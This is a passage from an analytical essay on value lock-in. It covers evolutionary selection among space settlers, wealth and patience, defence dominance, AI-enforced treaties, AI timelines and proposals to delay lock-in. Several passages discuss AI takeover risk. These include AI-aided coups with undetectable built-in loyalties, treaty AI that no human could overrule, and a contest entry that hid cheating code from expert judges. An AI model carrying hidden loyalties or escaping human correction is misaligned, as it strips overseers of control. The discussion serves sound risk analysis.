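Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, so the ones here are invented. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60, 70 and 50 percent gets a lower bound of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 percent. If they also see a 10 percent chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the bound falls to about 19 percent. To get the original 21 percent below 1 percent through confidence in world government alone, they would have to be more than 97 percent sure of one. This illustrates Assadi's point that dismissing an evolutionary future takes very confident beliefs about how the world will develop.

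The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. It could also be lower if competition doesn't always decide the future when the three conditions are absent. If it did so only half the time, the 21 percent would fall to about 10. Defining "strong" as strong enough to keep competition from deciding the future would avoid this, but then the formula would be true by definition and all the difficulty would lie in estimating the probabilities.

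### Settlers selected for speed

Hanson describes two routes to stable values, takeover and selection. Immortality alone doesn't guarantee a takeover. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. His most detailed account of where selection might lead is a much older paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models a wave of settlers spreading from star to star.

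He assumes that nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that settlers differ in their values or can change them, that each colony is free to act on its own, and that technology has stopped changing. Finally, he assumes that the wave of settlement has travelled far enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

A colony grows for s years and then launches ships at speed v towards stars a distance x away. If the ships need δ years to stop, the settlers' average speed is

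x / (s + δ + x/v).

A colony that stays longer can build more ships, but its descendants fall behind. If each colony launches N ships and on average one in A survives the journey, each colony founds an average of N/A new ones. Selection at the front favours the fastest average speed for which N/A is at least 1.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose stars are ten light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, ignoring the time needed to stop. Settlers who stay for 30 years launch 1,000 ships, of which two arrive, and they advance ten light-years every 50 years. Settlers who leave after 20 years launch only 500 ships, of which one arrives, but they advance ten light-years every 40 years. After a thousand years, the settlers who leave earlier are 50 light-years ahead, even though they only replace themselves at each step while the others multiply. Any colony at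 the front with more than one surviving descendant could have advanced faster by accepting fewer descendants.

In Hanson's model, colonies grow greatly at each star, but many colonists die travelling between stars. Selection strongly favors ships that are better at surviving collisions with dust. A million such ships at the front are worth as much as a trillion that are half as good at getting through it. Few colonists stay far behind the frontier, and those who do hurry to catch up. Colonists may leave behind large, quiet regions full of unused resources.

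This outcome could last for billions of years without people today being able to influence it. Suppose the first ships could carry either a humane charter or a ruthless one, and that after a million years selection would have produced the same hurried settlers from either. The choice of charter would then affect only the first million years, however long the final pattern lasted. The pattern would be extremely persistent but barely contingent, so the third premise of the argument for influence, that the result is still open, would be false.

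Competition doesn't always have a single winner, though. The philosopher Carlsmith points out in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If success depends on who else is around, different starting points could lead to different stable mixtures of values. It may also be undecided whether unrestrained competition happens at all. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Trying to influence that coordination might have lasting effects even if choosing a charter would not.

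The model also requires many generations of settlers, and Armstrong and Sandberg's long-range probes would allow only a few. But *Space races* notes that the long-range model isn't designed for the greatest speed, and that competition among the settlers might lead them to different strategies.

A more basic objection is that settlers with other goals could race just as hard and change their behaviour when the race was over. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. A group that wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives could send out the same probes as a group that wants only to spread, with an added instruction to start creating those lives once there is nothing left to claim. The instruction would be a tiny part of the probe's data. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over a journey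 of ten billion light-years. Even that delay could eventually decide the race in an endless universe, but the race has to end because cosmic expansion puts distant galaxies out of reach.

### Patience and ownership

The same reasoning applies to wealth. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* begins with a deliberately naive model in which resources produce more resources, and whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. Some owners spend part of their wealth and others reinvest all of it. If the spenders' wealth grows by 2 percent a year and the investors' by 3 percent, spenders who start with half of the world's wealth will have less than 1 percent of it after 500 years. Once the investors hold nearly all the wealth, each investor's share stops changing.

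Christiano thinks selection favours people who care about the distant future, whatever they want from it. A selfish miser who wants to own a galaxy and a philanthropist who wants to fill it with happy people have the same reason to save. He expects short-term desires, including most people's wishes for their own comfort, to lose influence.

Christiano accepts that the model hasn't fit the world so far, mainly because the most important resource is people, and nobody can decide what the next generation will value. Someone with 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of the world's output, because most output goes to wages. Governments tax large fortunes or break them up. Owners also die, and the managers they leave in charge never want exactly what the owners wanted.

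Machine intelligence might remove each of these obstacles. An owner with 1 percent of the world's resources would also own about 1 percent of its machine workers, and so receive 1 percent of the income from labour. The owner could probably choose the machines' values, and could appoint a machine manager that shared the owner's values and never died. If machines gained the vote, a proportionate share of voters would hold the owner's values too. Christiano concludes that it is plausible, though very far from certain, that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives will have very long-lasting consequences.

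Tomasik's first objection is luck. Some investors will back the next Google and others the next Pets.com, an online shop that failed, so shares of wealth will change by chance even if everyone is equally patient. Christiano replies that his argument only implies that shares are static in expectation. That is enough for someone who wants to maximise expected value, because a steady 1 percent of the world is worth as much to them as a 1 in 100 chance of all of it. But it doesn't establish lock-in, because if chance keeps moving wealth around for millions of years, the well-informed observer still can't tell whose values will prevail. A larger starting share could permanently change the odds without narrowing the possibilities much.

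War is a harder problem because it doesn't destroy wealth at random. People with similar values tend to live near each other, and Tomasik notes that Germany suffered such heavy losses in the Second World War partly because of the Nazis' atrocious values. Christiano concedes that if 10 percent of people held some set of values, everyone else might work together to stamp those values out, and that machine intelligence wouldn't change this.

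Tomasik sees redistribution as a milder version of the same thing. Coalitions of people or machines that want to take wealth from others will do so if they can. If one power grows too large, the others may unite against it, or they may join it and make it larger still, so its expected share doesn't stay fixed. The property system could also collapse, as almost every apparently robust political order has done. The French and Russian revolutions each destroyed a ruling class without sending the country back to the Stone Age, so a collapse need not stop the development of AI.

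Christiano's argument therefore needs something that protects owners from each other. Without it, investing well is only one of the skills that selection rewards.

### Can good values compete?

Carlsmith separates the work people do from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard to protect their children doesn't need to be good at fighting. Similarly, humans could become useless as workers after AGI while AI systems earned money and fought wars on their behalf. Human values would then survive if they were no harder to serve than anyone else's.

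Carlsmith calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. Someone who wants happy lives can do everything that a machine with the goal of making paperclips does, until it is time to use the resources.

The assumption doesn't rule out waste. Both sides might burn up whole solar systems to go slightly faster, or each might build a huge arsenal because the other has one. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone involved would prefer to stop, and better technology may help them make binding agreements.

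He worries more about what he calls locusts, agents that just want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a galaxy gets its owner to the next one 1 percent sooner. Neither the philanthropist nor the paperclip maker wants to do that, so they can agree not to. The locusts gain nothing from the agreement because they like burning galaxies. If the extra speed wins the race, other agents can't copy the strategy without destroying the galaxies they were racing for.

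Good values might have other competitive disadvantages. Their holders may refuse to lie or cause suffering, have to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to think while others act. Carlsmith also mentions agents who don't care what their successors value. Such agents can skip checking that each new generation of AI has the right goals, so competition might reduce the effort that keeps values stable.

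A handicap does more harm the longer the competition lasts. If two groups start equal and one grows 0.1 percent a year more slowly because it checks its successors carefully, its share falls from 50 percent to just under 49 after 50 years, but to below 1 percent after 5,000 years, as in the example of the two peoples. A group's values can therefore have little effect on its competitive success if the competition is short or the handicap is close to zero, and both are true of the instruction added to Shulman's probes. But a group that designs new minds for thousands of years, among rivals willing to take more risks, might face a long competition with a larger handicap.

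Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts could have some value. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if any sufficiently intelligent and reflective mind is conscious, they would be too. He is more doubtful that competition would preserve beauty or kindness to the weak. Overall, he thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least against locusts, even though the power to do so could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Hanson fears that power more. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies that regulated competition than under competition.

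### Defence dominance between the stars

Restraint would matter less if nobody could take a settled star by force. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how defence dominance could produce a lasting balance of power without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, whoever gets them first can keep them.

There are physical reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage in space. An invading fleet has to slow down before it arrives, which makes it visible. It also has only what it could carry, while the defenders have the industry of a whole star system. A beam of light arrives without warning, but nobody can redirect it on the way, so it works best against targets that stay on a predictable path. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space is mostly defence-dominant at about 80 percent. Carlsmith is surprised that people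 are so confident about this.

MacAskill notes that past periods of defence dominance were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. Borders would freeze permanently only if defence kept its advantage until technological maturity and afterwards. Defence would also have to work against attackers who don't want the territory, since self-replicating weapons like those described in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* might ruin a star system even if no one could capture it.

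If defence does prove stronger than attack, the way powers first divide the stars becomes extremely important. Owners might later trade star systems or give them away, but MacAskill expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first. He considers three ways of making that first division.

**Seizure.** If stars go to whoever reaches them first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins could hold nearly everything from then on. This rule gives everyone a reason to launch probes before thinking about what the probes should do. Ownership would remain unsettled if two fleets reached the same star at the same time, or if latecomers could dislodge a small outpost before it had built its defences.

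Auctioning the stars would avoid a race to claim them but favour whoever was richest at the time, perhaps because their AI company had recently done well. An auction also needs an authority that can stop the losing bidders from launching anyway, because a legal title held by someone on Earth won't stop a ship already travelling close to the speed of light towards an unguarded star.

The powers could divide the stars by a rule, such as an equal share for every person. This would need the same enforcement as an auction, and any mistake in the rule could become permanent. For example, if digital minds counted as people, someone could claim a larger share by making a billion copies of themselves before the count.

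Secure borders would lock in how the stars are divided, but the owners' values would be locked in only as far as each owner chose to preserve them. Defence dominance removes the pressure to become more competitive, but each group would still need its own protection against value drift. A group that no one could conquer might still abandon its founders' values over a million years. Defence dominance also wouldn't produce a global value lock-in if the owners began with very different values and felt free to change them.

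### Treaties enforced by AI

Powers that couldn't rely on defence might bind themselves by treaty instead. The usual obstacle is that nobody can make a sovereign state keep its word. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 percent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and the other country would have no guarantee that it wouldn't then demand more.

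AGI might make treaties between rival countries enforceable. MacAskill suggests that two countries could align all their military and police AI with the text of a treaty, so that neither side's forces would obey an order to break it. Each country would have to verify that the other had done so, which today's tools for inspecting AI systems don't allow. Both might want such a treaty because it would spare them a war. It could also bind them indefinitely. Assadi discusses a related proposal from Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", robots that former rivals would build together to enforce their agreements.

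Building anything with a rival gives the rival a chance to tamper with it. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked for software to check whether objects presented for nuclear disarmament were real warheads. Entrants had to write code that cheated but looked innocent to expert judges. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A language that allows mathematical proofs about programs might have prevented this trick. But the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved, and if future AI resembles today's machine learning systems, its code may be almost as hard to read as a brain.

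A treaty could also fail without any tampering. One country might hide a factory that makes soldiers outside the agreement, or a new power that had never signed might arise. The treaty's own machines might interpret a clause in a way that neither side intended, and by then no human army could overrule them. A treaty that permanently fixed each side's share of power would preserve the bargaining positions from the year it was signed, so countries that expected to grow stronger would have a reason to delay signing.

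If these problems were solvable, a treaty covering every power would be hard to distinguish from a world government. Assadi admits that the line between strong coordination and government is fuzzy. A narrower treaty could forbid only conquest and a few weapons, and let each power develop its values as it liked.

### Meeting other civilisations

An arrangement among humanity's descendants would not bind alien civilisations. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson estimates that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. Assadi's three conditions would have to hold again at every encounter with aliens, a complication he credits to Finnveden and leaves aside.

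If attack is feasible when two civilisations meet, selection starts again. A civilisation that had put everything into happy lives could lose to one that had put half of its resources into weapons. Knowing this, it might arm itself long before contact, giving up some of what it valued. If defence is much easier than attack, the two could stop at a shared border and each keep its values on its own side.

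*Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021), which discusses Hanson's work, describes such meetings as possible natural selection on a cosmological scale. They would happen at many distant points, and since no message travels faster than light, neither side could follow one policy at all of them. A civilisation's colonies might make peace in one galaxy and fight in another. Two branches of the same civilisation could face the same difficulty if they met after hundreds of millions of years apart, because they might be almost as foreign to each other as aliens.

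The expansion of the universe will eventually stop outsiders from arriving. According to *Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence*, the supercluster containing the Milky Way will have lost contact with everything outside it by about 150 billion years from now, and the smaller Local Group will be isolated later. Assadi estimates that galaxy groups will be isolated in tens of billions of years. On the longer estimate, if contact with aliens came in a billion years, values that held power from now until then would have lasted for less than 1 percent of the time in which outsiders could arrive. Those values could still affect the rest of that time by determining how much territory their holders had when they met the aliens, and how well they could defend it. Once groups of galaxies are isolated, no fleet can cross between them, but rivals within the same group can go on fighting.

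## Whether a lock-in event is near enough to steer

The argument holds only if a lock-in event is fairly near, because present influence fades during the wait for one. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts.

### The case for this century

He starts with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100 when he wrote in August 2025. If those odds are right, there would probably be decades left in this century in which someone could set up institutions that AGI enforces.

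He also expects AGI to speed up everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as humans, the total will grow at close to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a more than one in three chance that such an intelligence explosion starts within the next ten years.

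Rapid growth could turn a small lead into dominance. A country six months ahead of its nearest rival would be about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group seizes control.

The leaders would then have strong reasons to entrench themselves. New bioweapons or unusually persuasive ideologies might threaten their position, and surveillance that protected the public from the bioweapons could also protect the government from the ideologies. Longer lifespans would give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, since they would enjoy it for longer. Finnveden and colleagues add in *AGI and Lock-in* that if AGI speeds up wars and shifts of power, leaders may need a much more stable world just to survive their natural lifetimes.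 Once they had achieved that, making the world even more stable might take little extra effort.

MacAskill supports this with a long record of purges. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. The English case is good evidence that rulers want to entrench their values but often fail.

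If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of them among settlers could last even if nobody intended it to. MacAskill thinks space settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion.

Early dominance and early settlement both depend on AI greatly accelerating technology, so both become much less likely this century if that doesn't happen.

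### What a third of the variance means

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, but this estimate is easy to misread. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25.

MacAskill's estimate that the variance in how well the long-run future goes will fall by an expected third this century is compatible with two quite different scenarios. There could be a one in three chance that events settle completely whether the future is good, and a two in three chance that they settle nothing. Alternatively, events might never settle it, but by 2100 a well-informed observer would put the chance of the good future at either 79 or 21 percent. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that he sees a one in three chance of lock-in. He attributes most of the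 fall to causes other than extinction and AI takeover, so those other causes must account for more than a sixth of the present variance.

The figure depends on how likely he thinks different futures are and how much he values them. If the best futures are thousands of times better than ordinary good ones, nearly all the variance comes from whether we get one of the best. So two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much of the variance this century will remove.

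A fall in variance also doesn't show that anyone can steer the outcome. If luck decided which country won a race to build AGI, the variance would fall just as much as if voters had decided it.

### Securing ten years, then twenty, then forty

Rulers don't need to know at the start how to stay in power for a million years. A world government that reaches lock-in escape velocity secures its power for ten years at first, then twenty, then forty, always extending its hold faster than time passes.

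The range of things locked in can also grow over time. A group might first secure only its hold on office and fix particular laws later, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to much more. MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent lock-in exists, and that someone could probably reach escape velocity already.

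Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons why a gradual process would be easier to start:

- The rulers can spread the cost over time, paying at first for only a few decades of stability.
- They can begin before they have all the technology and learn to build more stable AGI as they go.
- They can postpone deciding which values to preserve. A group that is unsure what it wants could first protect itself from coups and wars, then reflect for hundreds of years and slowly become more confident.

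In the last case, the values might become highly stable without there ever being a moment at which they lock in. That makes the event hard to date, but some stages still offer a better chance to change the result than others. If the risk of falling starts at 10 percent and halves with each term, as in the earlier example, the government's chance of ever falling drops from about 19 percent at the start to about 5 percent after thirty years. By then, opponents who had waited for an obvious moment of lock-in would have missed most of their opportunity.

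In MacAskill's example, the American founders may turn out to have started such a process if AGI one day enforces the liberal values they wrote into the Constitution. Those values have changed and gained power since then, but they are still recognisable.

The Constitution's history doesn't look much like escape velocity, though. It took effect in 1789, and the Civil War began 72 years later. A constitution with a constant 1 in 250 chance of failing each year would have about a 39 percent chance of lasting from 1789 until now, so the Constitution's survival is no evidence that its risk of failure has been shrinking. The original text also protected slavery, so machines that enforced it exactly as written would have preserved something most Americans now consider an atrocity.

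The founders' influence would also depend on what would have happened without them. If another liberal country would otherwise have led the world in AI, they made less difference than it seems. They could not have known that machines might one day enforce a constitution. At best, their case shows that political work can last until a lock-in event, not that people can tell in advance which work will.

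### Are we at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". In a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill wrote that many longtermists he knew seemed to give a similar claim more than a 30 percent chance. He thought this was far too high, and developed his objections in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

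There he measures how influential people are by how much good they could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Money invested at a 5 percent real return grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who cares about the far future should usually invest and let later people spend the money, unless opportunities now are exceptionally good.

His first argument is that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is about one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, you would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if you are in that group as if you are not. For a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, that ratio is about three.

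MacAskill is also suspicious of the claim that we are among the most influential people ever. Someone who reaches that conclusion has most likely made a mistake in their reasoning, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, who called the chance to unify China "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell after about 15 years.

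In reply to the 2019 post, Ord argued that the starting odds should favour early people. He proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard way to set starting odds when little is known about how often something happens. MacAskill objects that this approach would have implied that the most influential people had very likely already lived, and that its result depends heavily on which group of people you compare yourself with.

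Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill's version assumes humanity will survive to have a vast population, although Parfit's point was that it might not. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the starting chance should be the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N, so small values of N matter a great deal. Even a 10 percent chance that the present generation is the last raises the starting chance to at least about 1 in 77,000.

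This is a good defence of the claim that we live at a time of unusual danger, but it gives much less support to the claim that value lock-in is near. The higher odds come from futures in which humanity dies out soon. If we consider only futures with trillions of people, where lasting values would matter most, the starting odds are as low as before.

MacAskill's own counterarguments are more useful. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can reach almost everyone, and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. If the economy grew at even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. So if there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within roughly these 10,000 years.

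Dividing that 10 percent equally among a hundred centuries gives this century a 0.1 percent chance. Raising that to 10 percent takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 110, instead of 10 million. That is still strong evidence, as MacAskill notes that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive, but measurements of how fast AI is improving could plausibly supply much of it.

His second argument is that people have become more influential over time as their knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, so they would have done better to leave their money to us. We should likewise expect our descendants to know more than we do. Mogensen replies that the argument depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems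 to count founding a religion that changes people's values as direct spending.

The argument also depends on good opportunities continuing, which someone who expects lock-in denies. If lock-in comes in 2060, people in 2100 may understand ethics much better than we do but have far less power to act on that understanding.

Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about random samples of people. He compares believing that our values will be the ones to last with believing that you are the smartest person alive. Somebody has to be the smartest, but nearly everyone who believes it of themselves is wrong. He allows that values may eventually stop changing, though probably not soon.

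### Doubts about a sudden takeover

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson challenges the step from AGI to world domination. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that could plausibly end with one power imposing its values forever is "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it soon overtakes everyone else. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen.

He was criticising MacAskill's 2022 book. The later essay relies less on a single AI racing ahead, since a country could become dominant over several years, and a stable division of the stars would need no takeover. But the country would still have to keep its advantage while rivals copied its methods, and the division would be stable only if defence remained easier than attack.

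Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history, but he calls lock-in a weak point in his case. He admits that his discussion of it is thin and that no detailed technical report supports it. His main reason for doubt is competition between societies, which better technology would not obviously remove.

He thinks most of his argument would survive without lock-in. This century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. That would make the century important for humans, but it would not let them predictably influence the next billion years if those years were full of unpredictable changes.

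Karnofsky argues more convincingly that this century might determine what kind of future follows. Governments might lock in whatever features of society they like, or competition might fill the galaxy with its most productive and aggressive inhabitants. People might also deliberately keep the world free and unpredictable. If all three are possible now, preventing the first two could have enormous effects, even though nobody could predict what would happen next in a free world.

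He also suggests that a society with repeated chances to choose lock-in could do so early, because digital people might live much faster than we do. If they ran a thousand times as fast as us, ten calendar years would give them 10,000 years of politics in which to make that choice.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Recent forecasts predict powerful AI much sooner than earlier ones did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

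Lifland and colleagues' largest single source of evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI is responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

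The same forecasters had reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that their expectations had barely changed. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. By November they judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Changing a forecast quickly is reasonable when strong evidence arrives, but changes this large are a reason not to treat 2027 as a fixed date.

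On the day that update appeared, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI might discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years unless people changed how they test drugs. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests.

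MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people and institutions will not speed up as much as technology. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But they conclude instead that leaders will have to make hard-to-reverse decisions without enough time to think. Both conclusions could be right. Hospitals might take decades to adopt new methods while a government automates its army in a few years, because it can waive its own rules. Slow social change would then do little to prevent an early lock-in, and might leave the public less able to resist one.

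### From AGI to lock-in

Lock-in need not follow soon after AGI. Finnveden and colleagues say developing AI with the right stabilising features could take more time, though they also think AI below human level in some areas might be enough for lock-in. The November forecast covers AI that can do all white-collar work, but a regime that wanted to replace its soldiers and police would also need robots. It would also have to win or share power, and then decide to make the arrangement permanent.

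Some people expect these steps to follow quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the more hopeful ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which power goes to a few dozen technology leaders and American officials, and humans start settling space around 2030. But the group is too divided to impose a crushing dictatorship, so its values might stay unsettled for much longer.

Influence depends heavily on the length of this gap. On the simple model used earlier, a political effort that lasts 50 years on average has an 83 percent chance of surviving an average wait of ten years, but less than a 5 percent chance of surviving an average wait of 1,000. Efforts may also end sooner after AGI. If AI compresses a century of change into a decade, an effort that would normally last 50 years on average might last only five, and its chance of surviving the average ten-year wait would fall to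 33 percent.

Earlier AGI changes the timing of lock-in more than its probability. Someone who gave AGI a 90 percent chance by 2100 can raise that to at most 100 percent, which would make lock-in this century about a tenth more likely if the chance of lock-in given AGI stayed the same. But if AGI arrives in 2028 instead of 2045, people will have 17 fewer years to decide who should control it and what rules it should enforce.

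## Choosing what to do before a lock-in event

Someone who thinks a lock-in event may come this century could try to prevent it, delay it, change who takes part in it, or change what it locks in. In the world government example, they could stop the government from forming, persuade its founders to wait fifty years before making the constitution permanent, get more countries a vote on the draft, or campaign for constitution A over constitution B.

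MacAskill collects proposals of all four kinds in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the last main essay in his series *Better Futures*. He expects many to prove misguided or even harmful on closer study. The proposals rely on different assumptions about how an action today could still matter in a million years.

### Preventing a lock-in

The lock-in MacAskill discusses most is a permanent autocracy. He draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe how advanced AI could help a small group stage a coup. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to an institution, or somebody could build in loyalties that nobody else can detect. A small group might also have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, restricting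 even senior executives' access to them, and having armies buy AI from several suppliers.

For such rules to affect the very long run, the danger has to end. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone sets up a permanent dictatorship, and new rules block every attempt for ten years before they lapse. If the danger never ends, the rules only postpone the dictatorship by ten years. If it ends after thirty years, the rules raise the chance of avoiding permanent dictatorship from 74 to 82 percent. But whatever ends the danger would have to last a very long time, so preventing one lock-in may depend on another.

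### Delaying a lock-in

Delay gives people more time to learn and organise before the decisive choice. MacAskill would like countries to delay claiming or settling large parts of space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without going to war. A restriction need not apply until an intelligence explosion begins, or until the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. He also suggests adding a clause to new space laws allowing travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, since the people involved consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

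*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty passed now could do harm if superintelligent AI would have helped people write a better one later. This is a good objection to a treaty that divides up the stars, but a weaker one to a clause that only requires a later agreement. A different risk of such a clause is that any country able to block the agreement could demand large concessions in return for its consent.

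New laws and institutions could also come with an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill proposes that major new laws should expire after perhaps 20 years, or after computers have done a certain amount of work, unless legislators reauthorise them. A deadline based on computer work would suit a world in which digital minds live through centuries of politics in a few calendar years. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

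An expiry date doesn't suit every institution. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (2026), a mathematical study of charitable foundations, finds conditions in which each of three arrangements is best:

- An open-ended life works well if the managers share the founders' goals, because they can adapt to events.
- A promise to last forever can be worth its cost if it encourages people to invest early.
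- A fixed end date protects the mission if later managers would keep the organisation going for its own sake.

A world government seems most likely to have the last problem. But countries might refuse to give up their nuclear weapons under a treaty that could lapse in 20 years.

Renewals also create repeated chances to make an arrangement permanent. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, analyse a divided electorate that votes repeatedly on an irreversible step. When the short-term effects vary from one vote to the next, a simple majority or a weak supermajority rule can lead voters to take the step quickly, even if society would do best never to take it. If voters decided every 20 years whether to make a temporary world government permanent, with a 5 percent chance of a yes each time, there would be only about an 8 percent chance that it was still temporary after a thousand years. If a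 stricter rule cut the chance of a yes to 0.1 percent per vote, the chance that it was still temporary would be 95 percent. MacAskill also worries that rival groups could spend enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal.

Slowing the intelligence explosion would delay many such decisions at once, but if either the United States or China slows down, the other could race ahead. Forethought sees some hope of avoiding this, because leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on an economy that doubles every six months, and spying makes it hard to cheat for long. The United States could begin by limiting how many power stations it builds each year, then wait for China to do the same.

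Another option is for one country, or one international project, to get so far ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead. MacAskill admits that this could produce a single extremely powerful body and so increase the risk of autocracy. A plan to delay lock-in could then cause the lock-in he most wants to prevent. He prefers versions that spread power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or the whole world.

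### Changing who takes part

The organisation that builds superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. It would have to decide whom the AI obeys, and the simplest answer is its own governing board. If AI then did nearly all the world's work, the board would control most of the economy. Who sits on the board could therefore matter more than any constitution it later wrote.

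For this reason, MacAskill favours an international project, or a national one with power widely distributed. Countries outside the project could also use the leverage they have. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and new factories take a long time to build. AI researchers have influence too, because companies compete to hire them, but they will lose most of it once AI does their jobs.

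These efforts can affect the far future only if the new participants would choose differently from the old ones and still have a say when the decisive choice is made. They also assume that a wider group would choose better. In an online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the grantmaker Tyler John said, in what he called a cynical and oversimplified view, that attempts to improve the long-run future are just long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He thinks the most neglected opportunities are those that don't shift power until the distant future, because few powerful people care what happens then.

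Digital minds make it harder to say who should take part in the decision. If they could vote, they might soon outnumber humans and determine the outcome, but excluding them might leave most of those affected without a say. MacAskill has no settled answer, but he worries that owners will get used to the profits from AI labour and train their systems not to ask for rights.

### Changing what a lock-in preserves

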